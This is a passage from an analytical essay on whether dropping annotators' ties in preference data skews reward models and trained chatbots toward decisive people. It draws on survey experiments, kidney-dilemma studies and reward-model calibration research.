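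| Method | Votes for winners | Votes for losers | Losers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips allowed, then dropped | 581 | 74 | 11.3% |
| Coin flips allowed, counted as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 22.7% |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 16.6% |

The first group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 answers. If those who flipped had the same preferences as those who chose, dropping the coin flips should reproduce the forced-choice result. If they had no preference, counting each flip as half a vote for each option should reproduce it. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01 for each).

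The forced-choice result lies between the other two, and we can use it to estimate how the hesitant people leaned. Assuming the groups were comparable, the first group would have given the losing patients 16.6% of its 930 votes, or about 154, if it had been unable to flip a coin. It gave them 74 even with that option, so the other 80 would have come from the 275 coin flips. The hesitant answers would therefore have split about 71 to 29, compared with 89 to 11 for the answers from people who chose.

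A reward model trained without the coin flips would overestimate how strongly people prefer the winning responses. With the 15 cases pooled, the Bradley–Terry gap would be 2.06, compared with 1.62 under forced choice. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each response would give a gap of 1.22, an underestimate of nearly the same size.

This pattern may support premise 3, but guessing could also produce it. Suppose 46% of the hesitant answers would have been random picks under forced choice, and the rest would have split 89 to 11 like everyone else's. The hesitant answers would again split 71 to 29, even though hesitant people had no distinctive values. McElfresh and colleagues allow for guessing in their models of forced choice, where a person who would rather flip a coin sometimes picks at random and sometimes reconsiders until they prefer one patient.

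In 13 of the 15 cases, the losing patient got a larger share of the votes under forced choice than among people who chose freely, though sometimes only slightly larger. The two exceptions were the cases with the most coin flips. In one of them, 35 of 62 people flipped the coin, but 54 of the 60 people in the forced-choice group picked the same patient. By the same subtraction as before, about 97% of the hesitant people in that case leaned towards the winner.

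McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Most people would rather flip a coin, but they overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker if they have to choose. Those who would flip a coin may also lean toward the lighter drinker but think one drink is a poor reason to deny someone a kidney.

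In another case, the hesitant people seem to have favored the losing patient by about two to one. Guessing alone would give an even split, so this could be a real difference in values, but the groups were too small to rule out an even split.

The groups also contained different people, so any chance difference between them would look like hesitant people favoring one answer. Each person gave 15 answers, and the significance test treated these as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow by almost half, and the difference between the results from dropping coin flips and from forcing a choice would be barely significant.

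The mix of cases explains little of the losers' low share. If people flipped the coin mostly in close cases and chose mostly in lopsided ones, that share would be lower even if hesitant and decisive people agreed about every patient. But giving all 15 cases equal weight raises it only from 11.3% to 11.5%.

### "Don't know" in a policy survey

A much larger experiment, reported in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), found a smaller effect. Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies on subjects such as abortion, border security and the minimum wage. Everyone could skip questions, but only a randomly chosen half saw a "don't know" option.

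People who saw the option chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time, while those without it skipped only 10 times in 19,240 answers, or 0.05%. If annotators behave similarly, a project that lets them skip comparisons but not mark ties will record almost no hesitation, however hesitant they are.

Offering a "don't know" option barely changed the balance of opinion among those who gave an opinion. Across the eight policies, it moved the split between support and opposition about 1 point further from 50–50, which could easily be due to chance. The only significant shift was also the largest, at 3 points on COVID vaccine mandates. If removing 15% of the answers caused a 1-point shift, the people who would have said "don't know" were on average only about 7 points closer to an even split than the rest.

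The "don't know" option made more difference among the 18% of participants who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. Without the option, this group split almost evenly between keeping and abolishing the estate tax. With it, more than half chose "don't know", and only 39% of the rest wanted to keep the tax. The option shifted the group's opinion by 5 to 7 points on three other policies, although one of those shifts was not statistically significant. On vaccine mandates, border security and capital gains tax, the group's opinion did not move in the predicted direction.

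Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that many people with little political knowledge guess when they can't say "don't know". They estimate that 37% of the participants who would have chosen "don't know" answered at random instead. The share was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. The others had a view but would have chosen "don't know" because it was easier, as Jon Krosnick's earlier experiments on "no opinion" options suggested.

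These estimates aren't evidence against premise 3, because they partly assume it's false. Elkjær and Wlezien assumed that people who had a view but would have said "don't know" held, on average, the same opinions as people who gave an answer. If the first group's values differ, the estimates either count some of that difference as guessing or understate how much guessing there was.

In the experiment, the same people also answered three of the questions twice, once with a "don't know" option and once without, in either order, and the results were similar. This design avoids having to compare different people, although some participants disliked it. One who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and then had to choose wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". A project that makes annotators choose will probably collect some answers like this.

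### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Guessing pulls results towards an even split, but some people say "don't know" when they do have an opinion. *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) examines a 1992 American survey that asked whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children go to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had a view, and 35.3% gave no opinion. Of those who gave one, 49.4% supported government action.

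Berinsky suspected that some opponents had kept quiet for fear of seeming racist, including people who objected for other reasons. Nobody in this survey had to choose, so he estimated the missing opinions with a selection model. The model treats answering and supporting as two connected decisions:

a person answers if a + u > 0

a person supports government action if b + e > 0

The predictions a and b are based on traits the survey measured, such as age, education and income, while u and e stand for everything it didn't measure. The model estimates ρ (rho), the correlation between u and e. If ρ is zero, people who stay silent hold the same views as people with similar measured traits who answer.

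The model can estimate ρ without the missing opinions because some people answer even though their traits make this unlikely. Something unmeasured must have made them willing to answer, so their u is probably high. If they also support integration more than their traits would predict, willingness to answer is correlated with support, and people who don't answer probably support it less.

Berinsky found a ρ of 0.75, and correcting for it reduced estimated support for government action from 49.4% to 35.9%. If the corrected figure describes the whole sample, only about 11% of the people who gave no opinion would have supported it. That seems very low, and it depends on the model's assumptions. For example, Berinsky used political knowledge to predict who would answer but not who would support integration, so the estimate could be wrong if better-informed people also think differently about integration.

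Berinsky checked the method against the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election. Shortly before the election, polls put David Dinkins, who was black, 14 to 18 points ahead of Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, but Dinkins won by less than two points. In the poll Berinsky used, 14% of voters were undecided and Dinkins had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. The uncorrected model put his share at 55.3% and the corrected one at 51.8%, close to the actual 51.2%.

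This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from only one election. Undecided voters would have had to favor Giuliani by almost four to one to account for the whole difference between the poll and the result. Some of that difference could also have come from turnout, or from people who told pollsters they would vote for Dinkins and then didn't.

On other subjects, the missing opinions can lean the other way. In the book *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky argues that polls understate support for welfare programs because people who would naturally support them are more likely to say "don't know". He calls the general problem "exclusion bias". *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* describes a similar pattern, in which poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do answer. Since well-informed people tend to be richer,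 polls can overstate how economically conservative the public is.

Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason people answer "don't know". *The willingness to state an opinion* argues that income also affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions. Such answers are common even when the question is very broad. LSE (2023) reports that over sixty years, about 11% of Americans' answers to a question about the country's most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", compared with 3.5% that named health care.

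Dropping "don't know" answers can make the public look more liberal than it is on race and more conservative than it is on welfare. Annotators may also mark ties for different reasons, either to hide an unwelcome view or because they doubt their right to judge. A developer who assumed every tie leans the same way could therefore correct the results on one topic and distort them on another.

### Inconsistent annotators

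More recent evidence comes from ratings of AI safety data, although it concerns people who contradict themselves rather than people who hesitate. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 requests to a chatbot were. The scale ran from 0 (such as a question about the weather) to 100 (such as asking how to traffic children across borders). Most of the requests were borderline.

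Ghafouri and colleagues, whose paper has also appeared as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used these ratings to measure inconsistency. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for a random set of requests

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (r = −0.65). The less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half.

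The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and recorded whether a majority rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The effect appears smaller in the appendix, where using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together, those are 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two comparisons.

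These results don't show how hesitant annotators judge harm. The scale had no "unsure" option, and a hesitant person can be consistent. Owen might rate every difficult request at 50 because he can see both sides. Petra might rate a request at 90 and a reworded version at 10 a few days later, without hesitating either time.

The measure can also count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five requests about computer security, ranging from a student's question to a plan for an attack. Someone who rates them 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 has a much higher variance than someone who rates them all 90, even if both would give the same ratings again. A strict annotator who objects to nearly everything on a sensitive theme may therefore look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings.

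Other evidence in the paper shows instability more clearly. In a separate dataset, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the harm data, one person gave ratings of 93 and 12 to two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

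Ghafouri and colleagues argue for excluding non-attitudes, which are ratings from people who have no real preference. Averaging can't recover a preference that someone never had, they argue, so a reward model trained on a random score for a greeting will learn noise as if it were a human value. They say inattention alone doesn't explain the problem, because annotators who passed attention checks still changed their ratings when only the wording changed. But they also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering such people out improves a reward model.

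Li and colleagues argue that disagreement should be kept in the data because people with different values have legitimate reasons to disagree about borderline requests, and averaging their ratings loses that information. Models that took account of individual annotators predicted their ratings better, which suggests that some of the disagreement was systematic. However, the annotators' measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

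The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about a person who contradicts themselves and the other is about people who differ from each other. Hesitant annotators could belong to either group. If Owen would pick the gentler response 80% of the time when pressed, his tie leaves out a preference that the developer should want. If he would pick it half the time, his tie gives little evidence about which response should win.

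Counting random guesses mostly adds noise, whereas leaving out hesitant people who have a real lean can change which response wins. This is a reason to keep hesitant people's answers when many annotators judge each comparison. With only five annotators, two or three guesses can easily decide the result by chance.

### How large the shift is likely to be

If every answer to a question is either decided or hesitant, the formula for dropped ties simplifies to

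shift = share of hesitant answers × (result among decided answers − result among hesitant answers)

The results above give these rough values:

| Question | Hesitant answers | Gap between decided and hesitant | Shift from dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, all 15 cases | 30% | 18 points | 5 points |
| Eight policies, everyone | 15% | 7 points | 1 point |
| Estate tax, people with little political knowledge | 56% | 18 points | 10 points |
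| School integration, by Berinsky's model | 35% | 38 points | 14 points |

The kidney pilot's figures are very close to those in the invented car keys example, where 32% of answers were ties and the gap was 17 points. A shift of that size changed none of the 15 kidney results. As on Chatbot Arena, it would reverse only close contests.

In the first three rows, the hesitant answers were closer to an even split than the decided ones, as they would be if many hesitant people were guessing. The main effect of dropping them is to make the majority look larger. School integration is the only row where the missing answers seem to lean strongly to one side. Dropping them there makes a clear minority look like half the public.

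The shift could be about a point or less if annotators mark a tenth of comparisons as ties and the people who do so lean much like everyone else. It could exceed 10 points on a topic where a third of the answers are ties and most of the people giving them share a view they would rather not record. The shift could also be large on specialist questions, such as comparing two answers about tax law, if most annotators know too little to choose.

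## Whether the imbalance reaches the trained model

Premise 4 is that training carries the dataset's tilt into the finished model. If it doesn't, users won't notice the tilt, even if dropping ties shifts the dataset by several points. In the car keys example, dropping ties moved the recorded vote for "take the keys" from 49% to 54.6%. A chatbot trained on those records might favor the decisive annotators' answer and tell more families to take the keys. It might also sound far more certain than such a divided group of annotators would justify. These outcomes are separate, because a model could be just as overconfident while favoring the hesitant annotators' answer. Most of the available evidence is about overconfidence.

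### How training can enlarge a small lead

If the last training step works perfectly, the AI model's chances of giving responses A and B end up in the ratio

P(A) / P(B) = starting ratio × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β (beta) is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, a common setting. With the gap of +0.18 that results from dropping ties, the trained model recommends taking the keys 86% of the time. With the gap of −0.04 from everyone's votes, it does so 40% of the time. A difference of less than 6 points in the records has become one of 46 points in the advice. If β were 1, the model would simply reproduce the recorded shares.

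The same formula makes a model overconfident even when the data contain no imbalance. If 60% of people prefer a response and all of them vote, a β of 0.1 leads the model to give that response 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical result, and a reward model learns about each pair from thousands of other pairs, so the effect could be much smaller.

### Reward models on divided and tied comparisons

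Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models from 2024 could recognize a close question. They used individual annotators' answers from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four people who could choose a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, for which the researchers worked out preferences from annotators' separate scores for each response.

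They counted a comparison as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. This described 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. An agreed preference was one where nobody rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie was one where most annotators saw no winner. The researchers then recorded the probability that each reward model gave to whichever response it favored:

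| Reward model | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every annotator's label | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, every annotator's label | 72% | 63% |
| Skywork, a larger public model, tested on MultiPref | 84% | 76% |

This measure can't fall below 50%, and small random errors in the scores will push it higher even on a perfect tie, so a figure of 58% is not very concerning. Skywork's 76% is more concerning because most annotators thought those responses were equal.

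The reward models did worse on divided comparisons. One of them, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed preferences than for agreed ties. Given a random pair of comparisons, one strongly divided and one agreed, a well-calibrated reward model should usually show the smaller gap on the divided one. The standard models did so only 40 to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

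These results show overconfidence, but they mostly concern disagreement between annotators rather than hesitation by a single annotator. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagree about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one is better, though each annotator may have been quite sure. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check whether the reward models favored the responses that decisive annotators liked.

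A 2026 experiment, partly on the same datasets, links overconfidence to how developers combine votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained reward models on the same comparisons, using either the share of votes for each response or only the majority's choice. Majority labels produced larger gaps. The researchers evaluated the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, an average squared error on which lower is better and a constant guess of 50% gets 0.25. For models trained on MultiPref and tested on PPE-P, a set of human preferences, vote shares gave 0.236 and majority labels gave 0.295. The majority-label model picked the preferred response 57% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities scored worse than a constant guess of 50%.

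On RewardBench, where one response is usually plainly better, majority labels lowered the score from 0.209 to 0.194, an improvement. Confidence seems to do harm mainly on questions that divide people. The effect also reached a small language model, whose quality soon fell when the researchers trained it against the majority-label reward model, as measured by a separate, stronger reward model. But majority labels discard the minority's votes as well as ties, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from losing the ties.

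Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing ties themselves. They compared a reward model that ignored ties and strength of preference with one that used both. On MultiPref, the first model identified the preferred response 53.3% of the time and the second 66.4%. However, the two models also had different training formulas, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 66.3%, so the ties probably contributed little to the accuracy. The model that used ties was better at spotting divided comparisons, ranking them correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 43.8 to 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry models.

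### Changing who annotates

Researchers can test whether a model reflects its annotators' views by training it on different people's labels. Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues did this for content moderation in *Whose Preferences?* (2024). They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator should treat both alike. They combined the answers with older data and trained small classifiers, each on one demographic group's labels.

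Classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races and age groups differed in accuracy on a shared test, so it mattered who supplied the labels. But training on a group's own labels often didn't make a classifier better at predicting that group's answers. The classifier trained on women's labels matched men's answers 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the one trained on men's labels. Classifiers trained on Democrats' and Republicans' labels predicted Republicans' answers about equally well (58.8% and 58.9%). White annotators were an exception, as the classifier trained on their own labels matched their answers 66.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the one trained on non-white annotators' labels.

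This is evidence against assuming that whoever supplies the most labels gets a model that agrees with them. Agis Lerner and colleagues also compared a classifier that weighted every label equally with a vote among the group classifiers, which gave each group equal weight. The vote was significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. Part of that gain may come from combining several classifiers, which tends to improve accuracy however the groups are weighted. The labels were also people's guesses about what the average American would say, and those guesses may vary less between groups than people's own opinions.

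### Language models that rarely flip a coin

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models from 2024 and 2025 the kind of kidney dilemma that McElfresh and colleagues had given people. Each model judged each of 14 pairs of patients 60 times. When they had to choose, people picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2% for the models. The models hardly ever flipped a coin when they were allowed to. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people.

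The researchers replaced the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely expressed indecision.

Additional training made more difference. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 answers from the 132 people in the earlier experiment who could flip a coin. Models that had never chosen the coin now chose it often, which is direct evidence that hesitation in training data can affect a model's behavior. But they weren't good at choosing when to flip. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

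That test is very strict, because the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. If people choose to flip a coin in 30% of answers, as in the kidney pilot, and a model flips at random, 70% of its flips won't match the person's answer. The trained models seem to have learned that people hesitate, but not much about when they do.

Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested more everyday dilemmas in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people on 2,262 requests for advice, with ten people judging each. Only 7% of the judgments were neutral. The researchers counted these as half-votes and report that leaving them out changed none of their main conclusions. With so few neutral answers, even an 18-point gap between hesitant and decided answers would shift the overall result by only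 1.3 points.

People's choices were also similar across demographic groups. For example, 41% of women and 43% of men chose the more empathetic action. The largest gap between sizable groups, again on empathy, was 6 points, between people aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%). The researchers didn't break the results down by how often people answered "neutral", so these figures don't show whether people who often did would have chosen differently.

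The study asked each of 25 language models for advice 20 times on each dilemma. Where people split evenly, a model on average recommended the same action more than 91% of the time. This figure compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of ten people, and Petra might also give the same advice 20 times. But when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%, so the models also agreed with each other more than people did.

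The models were certain partly because their instructions required them to recommend exactly one action. Without that rule, most of them often responded that either option was possible. A chatbot may therefore seem sure because a user or researcher demanded a straight answer.

The models favored bold action in some cases and caution in others, although models that had absorbed decisive people's taste for bold action might be expected to favor it consistently. Grok 4 advised a user to book a trip to Iceland before a five-minute sale ended, although all the annotators preferred to wait. Gemini 3 Flash advised another user to ignore a colleague's damaging lies, although 80% of annotators would have confronted the colleague at once.

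### AI judges as annotators

Developers also use AI models to compare responses, both for evaluation and, as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes, for learning from AI feedback. If these models record fewer ties than people do, replacing human annotators with them will remove hesitation from the data before anyone decides how to weight it.

How often an LLM judge declares a tie depends heavily on the task and the format. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of single-turn Chatbot Arena comparisons as ties, including cases where both answers were poor, and it did poorly at identifying the ones that people had labeled as ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs when it scored them one at a time, but almost always picked a winner when it compared them directly.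 *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates from about 24% to over 45% when models compared the relevance of two passages. It concludes that the models often failed to detect that one passage was better and defaulted to a tie.

Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge separately on ties and disagreements. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of comparisons where annotators agreed on a preference but only 42.6% of those they agreed were ties, so it could partly detect when people found two responses equal. It named a winner in 76.0% of comparisons that strongly divided annotators. A dataset labeled by this judge would keep many of the ties but present many of the disputed comparisons as having a clear winner.

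More recent judges still differ from people. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. The judges could choose either version or a tie, and they matched the human label 44 to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Both people and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred labeled advertisements at the end, but the model's preference was much stronger. According to the fitted scores, people who picked a side would choose the end over an average alternative about 63% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 would choose it about 94% of the time.

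People also disagree about when to call a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) found that pairs of AI judges agreed on 82 to 91% of comparisons when both named a winner, but on only 66 to 76% when ties counted as answers. It cites earlier human figures of 81% and 63%, respectively. More ties wouldn't always be an improvement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a tie is the right answer when two responses have the same content, but loses information when one is moderately better.

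### Separating hesitation from other causes

Reward models can become overconfident for reasons unrelated to hesitant annotators. In some datasets, each record's winner is the best of N responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that the gaps between fitted scores then grow in proportion to N, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Another cause arises in the last training step, when developers typically treat the reward model's predictions as the truth, however uncertain they are (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026).

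None of these studies trained models on the same comparisons with hesitant annotators kept, dropped and reweighted. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. A few hundred annotators all judge the same pairs with a tie button, then choose a side on every pair they tied.
2. The researchers use half of the pairs to measure each annotator's decision rate and keep the other half for training.
3. They train reward models on several versions of the training half. One drops the ties, one counts them as half-votes, one uses the sides that annotators chose when pressed, and one drops the ties but reweights the remaining records so that every annotator counts equally. A control version uses the pressed choices but removes records at random until it is as small as the version without ties.
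4. They train copies of one language model against each reward model, with the same β and several repeated runs.
5. They test the copies on new pairs where decisive and hesitant annotators, when pressed, mostly choose different responses.

If dropping ties helps decisive annotators, the copy trained without ties should match their choices more often than the control copy. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 test pairs if the copies' answers were independent, and fewer if they gave the same answer to most pairs. To check for overconfidence, the researchers would compare each reward model's probabilities with the split among annotators. If the model trained on the choices everyone made when pressed were as overconfident as the one trained without ties, the missing ties wouldn't be the cause of the overconfidence.

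## Whether decisive people should count for more

Giving decisive people more weight is a fault only if they have no claim to it, which is premise 5. A developer could defend the extra weight by arguing that people choose firmly when more is at stake for them, that firm answers are more often right, or that a reward model learns more from them.

### What is at stake for the person

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imagined company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well-off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose advice that could decide whether they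 can afford college. Doing the most good on average would therefore mean giving the poorer students' answers more weight.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example. Suppose 70% of people value response A at 1 point more than response B, and the other 30% value it at 10 points less. On average, A is worse by 2.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the majority pick A 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so A gets 51.2% of the votes and the higher score. Each person in the minority has a preference ten times as strong but only about twice the effect on the gap between the scores, because nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time.

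Whether decisive people have too much influence therefore depends on the standard used. If each person's lean should count equally, even forced choice favors people who choose consistently. But forced choice gives people with very strong preferences too little influence if the goal is to maximize average utility, so margins and scaled losses are an improvement by that standard. Aouad and colleagues also prove, however, that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response with more than half the votes also has the higher average utility. Extra weight for strong preferences is needed only when the strong feelings are mostly on one side, as with the Pell Grant.

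How readily someone chooses is also a poor measure of what they have at stake. Suppose Petra is sure that taking the father's car keys is the better advice, but only by 1 point. Owen, whose father once caused a crash, thinks the gap between the two responses is 8 points, but he is only 60% sure that "take the keys" is the better one. He should expect it to be better by 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.6 points, which is more than Petra's 1. Because he is so unsure, he marks a tie, and the developer drops his vote even though he has more at stake than Petra.

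This reply doesn't cover everyone who is torn. If Owen were certain that the merits of the two responses balanced exactly, he would lose nothing whichever won, however much he cared about road safety. A developer who wanted the highest average utility could then ignore his vote on this pair. But if he finds the responses on a par, in Chang's sense, it isn't clear that any number describes the gap between them.

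Preference strength is hard to measure directly because people have no common scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, since faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. Because some people answer faster than others, the method can rank each annotator's answers separately. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, it matched ordinary training using 61 to 83% of the data. Petra's response times can thus suggest which of her choices she feels strongly about, but they don't show whether she feels more strongly than Owen.

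Votes alone also can't settle whether decisive people should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations. In the first, half the people value B 3 points more than A, and the other half value it 1 point less. In the second, half value B 1 point more than A, and the other half value it 3 points less. Both populations split their votes evenly, but B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second.

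*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, because the steps on a rating scale have no fixed size. Money gives everyone the same units, but the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. A student who needs the Pell Grant might be able to offer only $5 for information about it, while a rich student might offer $20 to avoid reading two extra paragraphs. Annotators would also have a reason to exaggerate if strong preferences counted for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that even under ordinary training, annotators can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

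### Whether firm answers are more often right

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. On those, it makes sense to give more weight to people who are usually right. If annotators make their mistakes independently and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the best weight for each vote is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the annotator's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Someone who does no better than a coin gets nothing, however confident they are.

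In a hypothetical example, a careless rater and a doctor who assesses older drivers each judge 100 pairs of responses about the risks of driving with memory loss. The careless rater picks a side every time after reading the first line and is right on 55% of pairs. The doctor often finds that the evidence points both ways, marks 40 pairs as ties, and is right on 90% of the other 60. If the developer drops ties, the careless rater gets 1.7 times the doctor's total weight. By the formula, each of the doctor's choices should count about 11 times as much as one of the careless rater's. Some of the doctor's ties may also be correct judgments that neither response is better.

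Petra, by contrast, might be quick and right 90% of the time if she had spent years as a driving examiner, and she would then deserve a large weight. The developer would learn this by checking her answers against known correct ones, since her decision rate would be much like the careless rater's.

The evidence on confidence discussed earlier supports the same conclusion. In the small memory experiment, people repeated their own "much better" judgments more often than their "slightly better" ones. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, and comparisons between people give less reason to trust confidence. Ruisch and Stern found conservatives more confident than liberals across many tasks but almost never more accurate.

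Developers can weight annotators by reliability without rewarding decisiveness, although the two are easy to confuse. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives a comparison more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on it. The method uses ties when estimating which response people prefer but ignores them when measuring agreement. Two votes for A and three ties would therefore count as unanimous agreement, even if the three annotators who chose a tie were the most reliable in the project.

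### Clear choices as training data

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues on efficiency grounds for giving decisive preferences more weight. A single vote will usually show the majority preference if 90% of people prefer A, but it is close to a coin flip if only 55% do. Training treats both votes as equally certain.

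The team trained a first reward model on Anthropic's public preference data and used it to score both responses in every pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the widest gaps, and used those to train chat models. GPT-4 compared the chat models' answers with the ones that annotators had preferred in the dataset. The chat models won this often:

| Chat model | Trained on all pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with wide gaps | Share of pairs in that subset |
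|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These gains are sizable, but the table reports the best subset for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The new reward models predicted held-out human choices about as accurately as before, so the evidence of improvement depends on GPT-4's judgment. For Llama 2 and Mistral, filtering beyond the best point made the results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model had by then learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

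These results don't justify giving decisive people extra weight, because the gaps describe pairs of responses, not annotators. The filter removes a close pair whether Petra or Owen judged it. If clear pairs make better training data, a developer can collect more of them from everyone. The results support dropping some close pairs when the aim is a chatbot that GPT-4 judges to be better, but they don't show whose preferences that chatbot follows.

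### The voting rule inside standard training

Standard training already has a rule for combining the votes of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting score that equals the average share of comparisons a response wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often.

Their example has three options. Suppose these are replies to the writer who wants to send a short story to a magazine, and 100 people compare every pair, always choosing the reply that is worth more to them:

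| Reply | Value to the 100 people | Average value | Comparisons won, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | 10 for 60 people, 0 for 40 | 6 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Mild critique | 3 for 90 people, 1 for 10 | 2.8 | 40 + 90 = 130 |
| Standard checklist | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

The blunt critique has by far the highest average value and beats each rival by 60 votes to 40. The reward model still scores the mild critique highest, because the mild critique beats the checklist so heavily. Without the checklist, the blunt critique would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind about the two critiques.

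Dropping ties can move this result in either direction, and it improves average welfare only if hesitant people have less at stake. If half of the 40 people who prefer the mild critique to the blunt one mark that pair as a tie, the mild critique falls to 110 wins and the blunt one comes first. Giving decisive people more weight helps in this case, because the people who hesitated had at most 3 points at stake and those who chose the blunt critique had at least 7. But if half of the 60 people who prefer the blunt critique hesitate instead, it falls to 90 wins and the mild critique's lead grows from 10 to 40.

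In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how far the result can fall below the best average. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the utility they could have had. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between two utilities multiplied by a number s. The higher s is, the more reliably people pick the response they value more.

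If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

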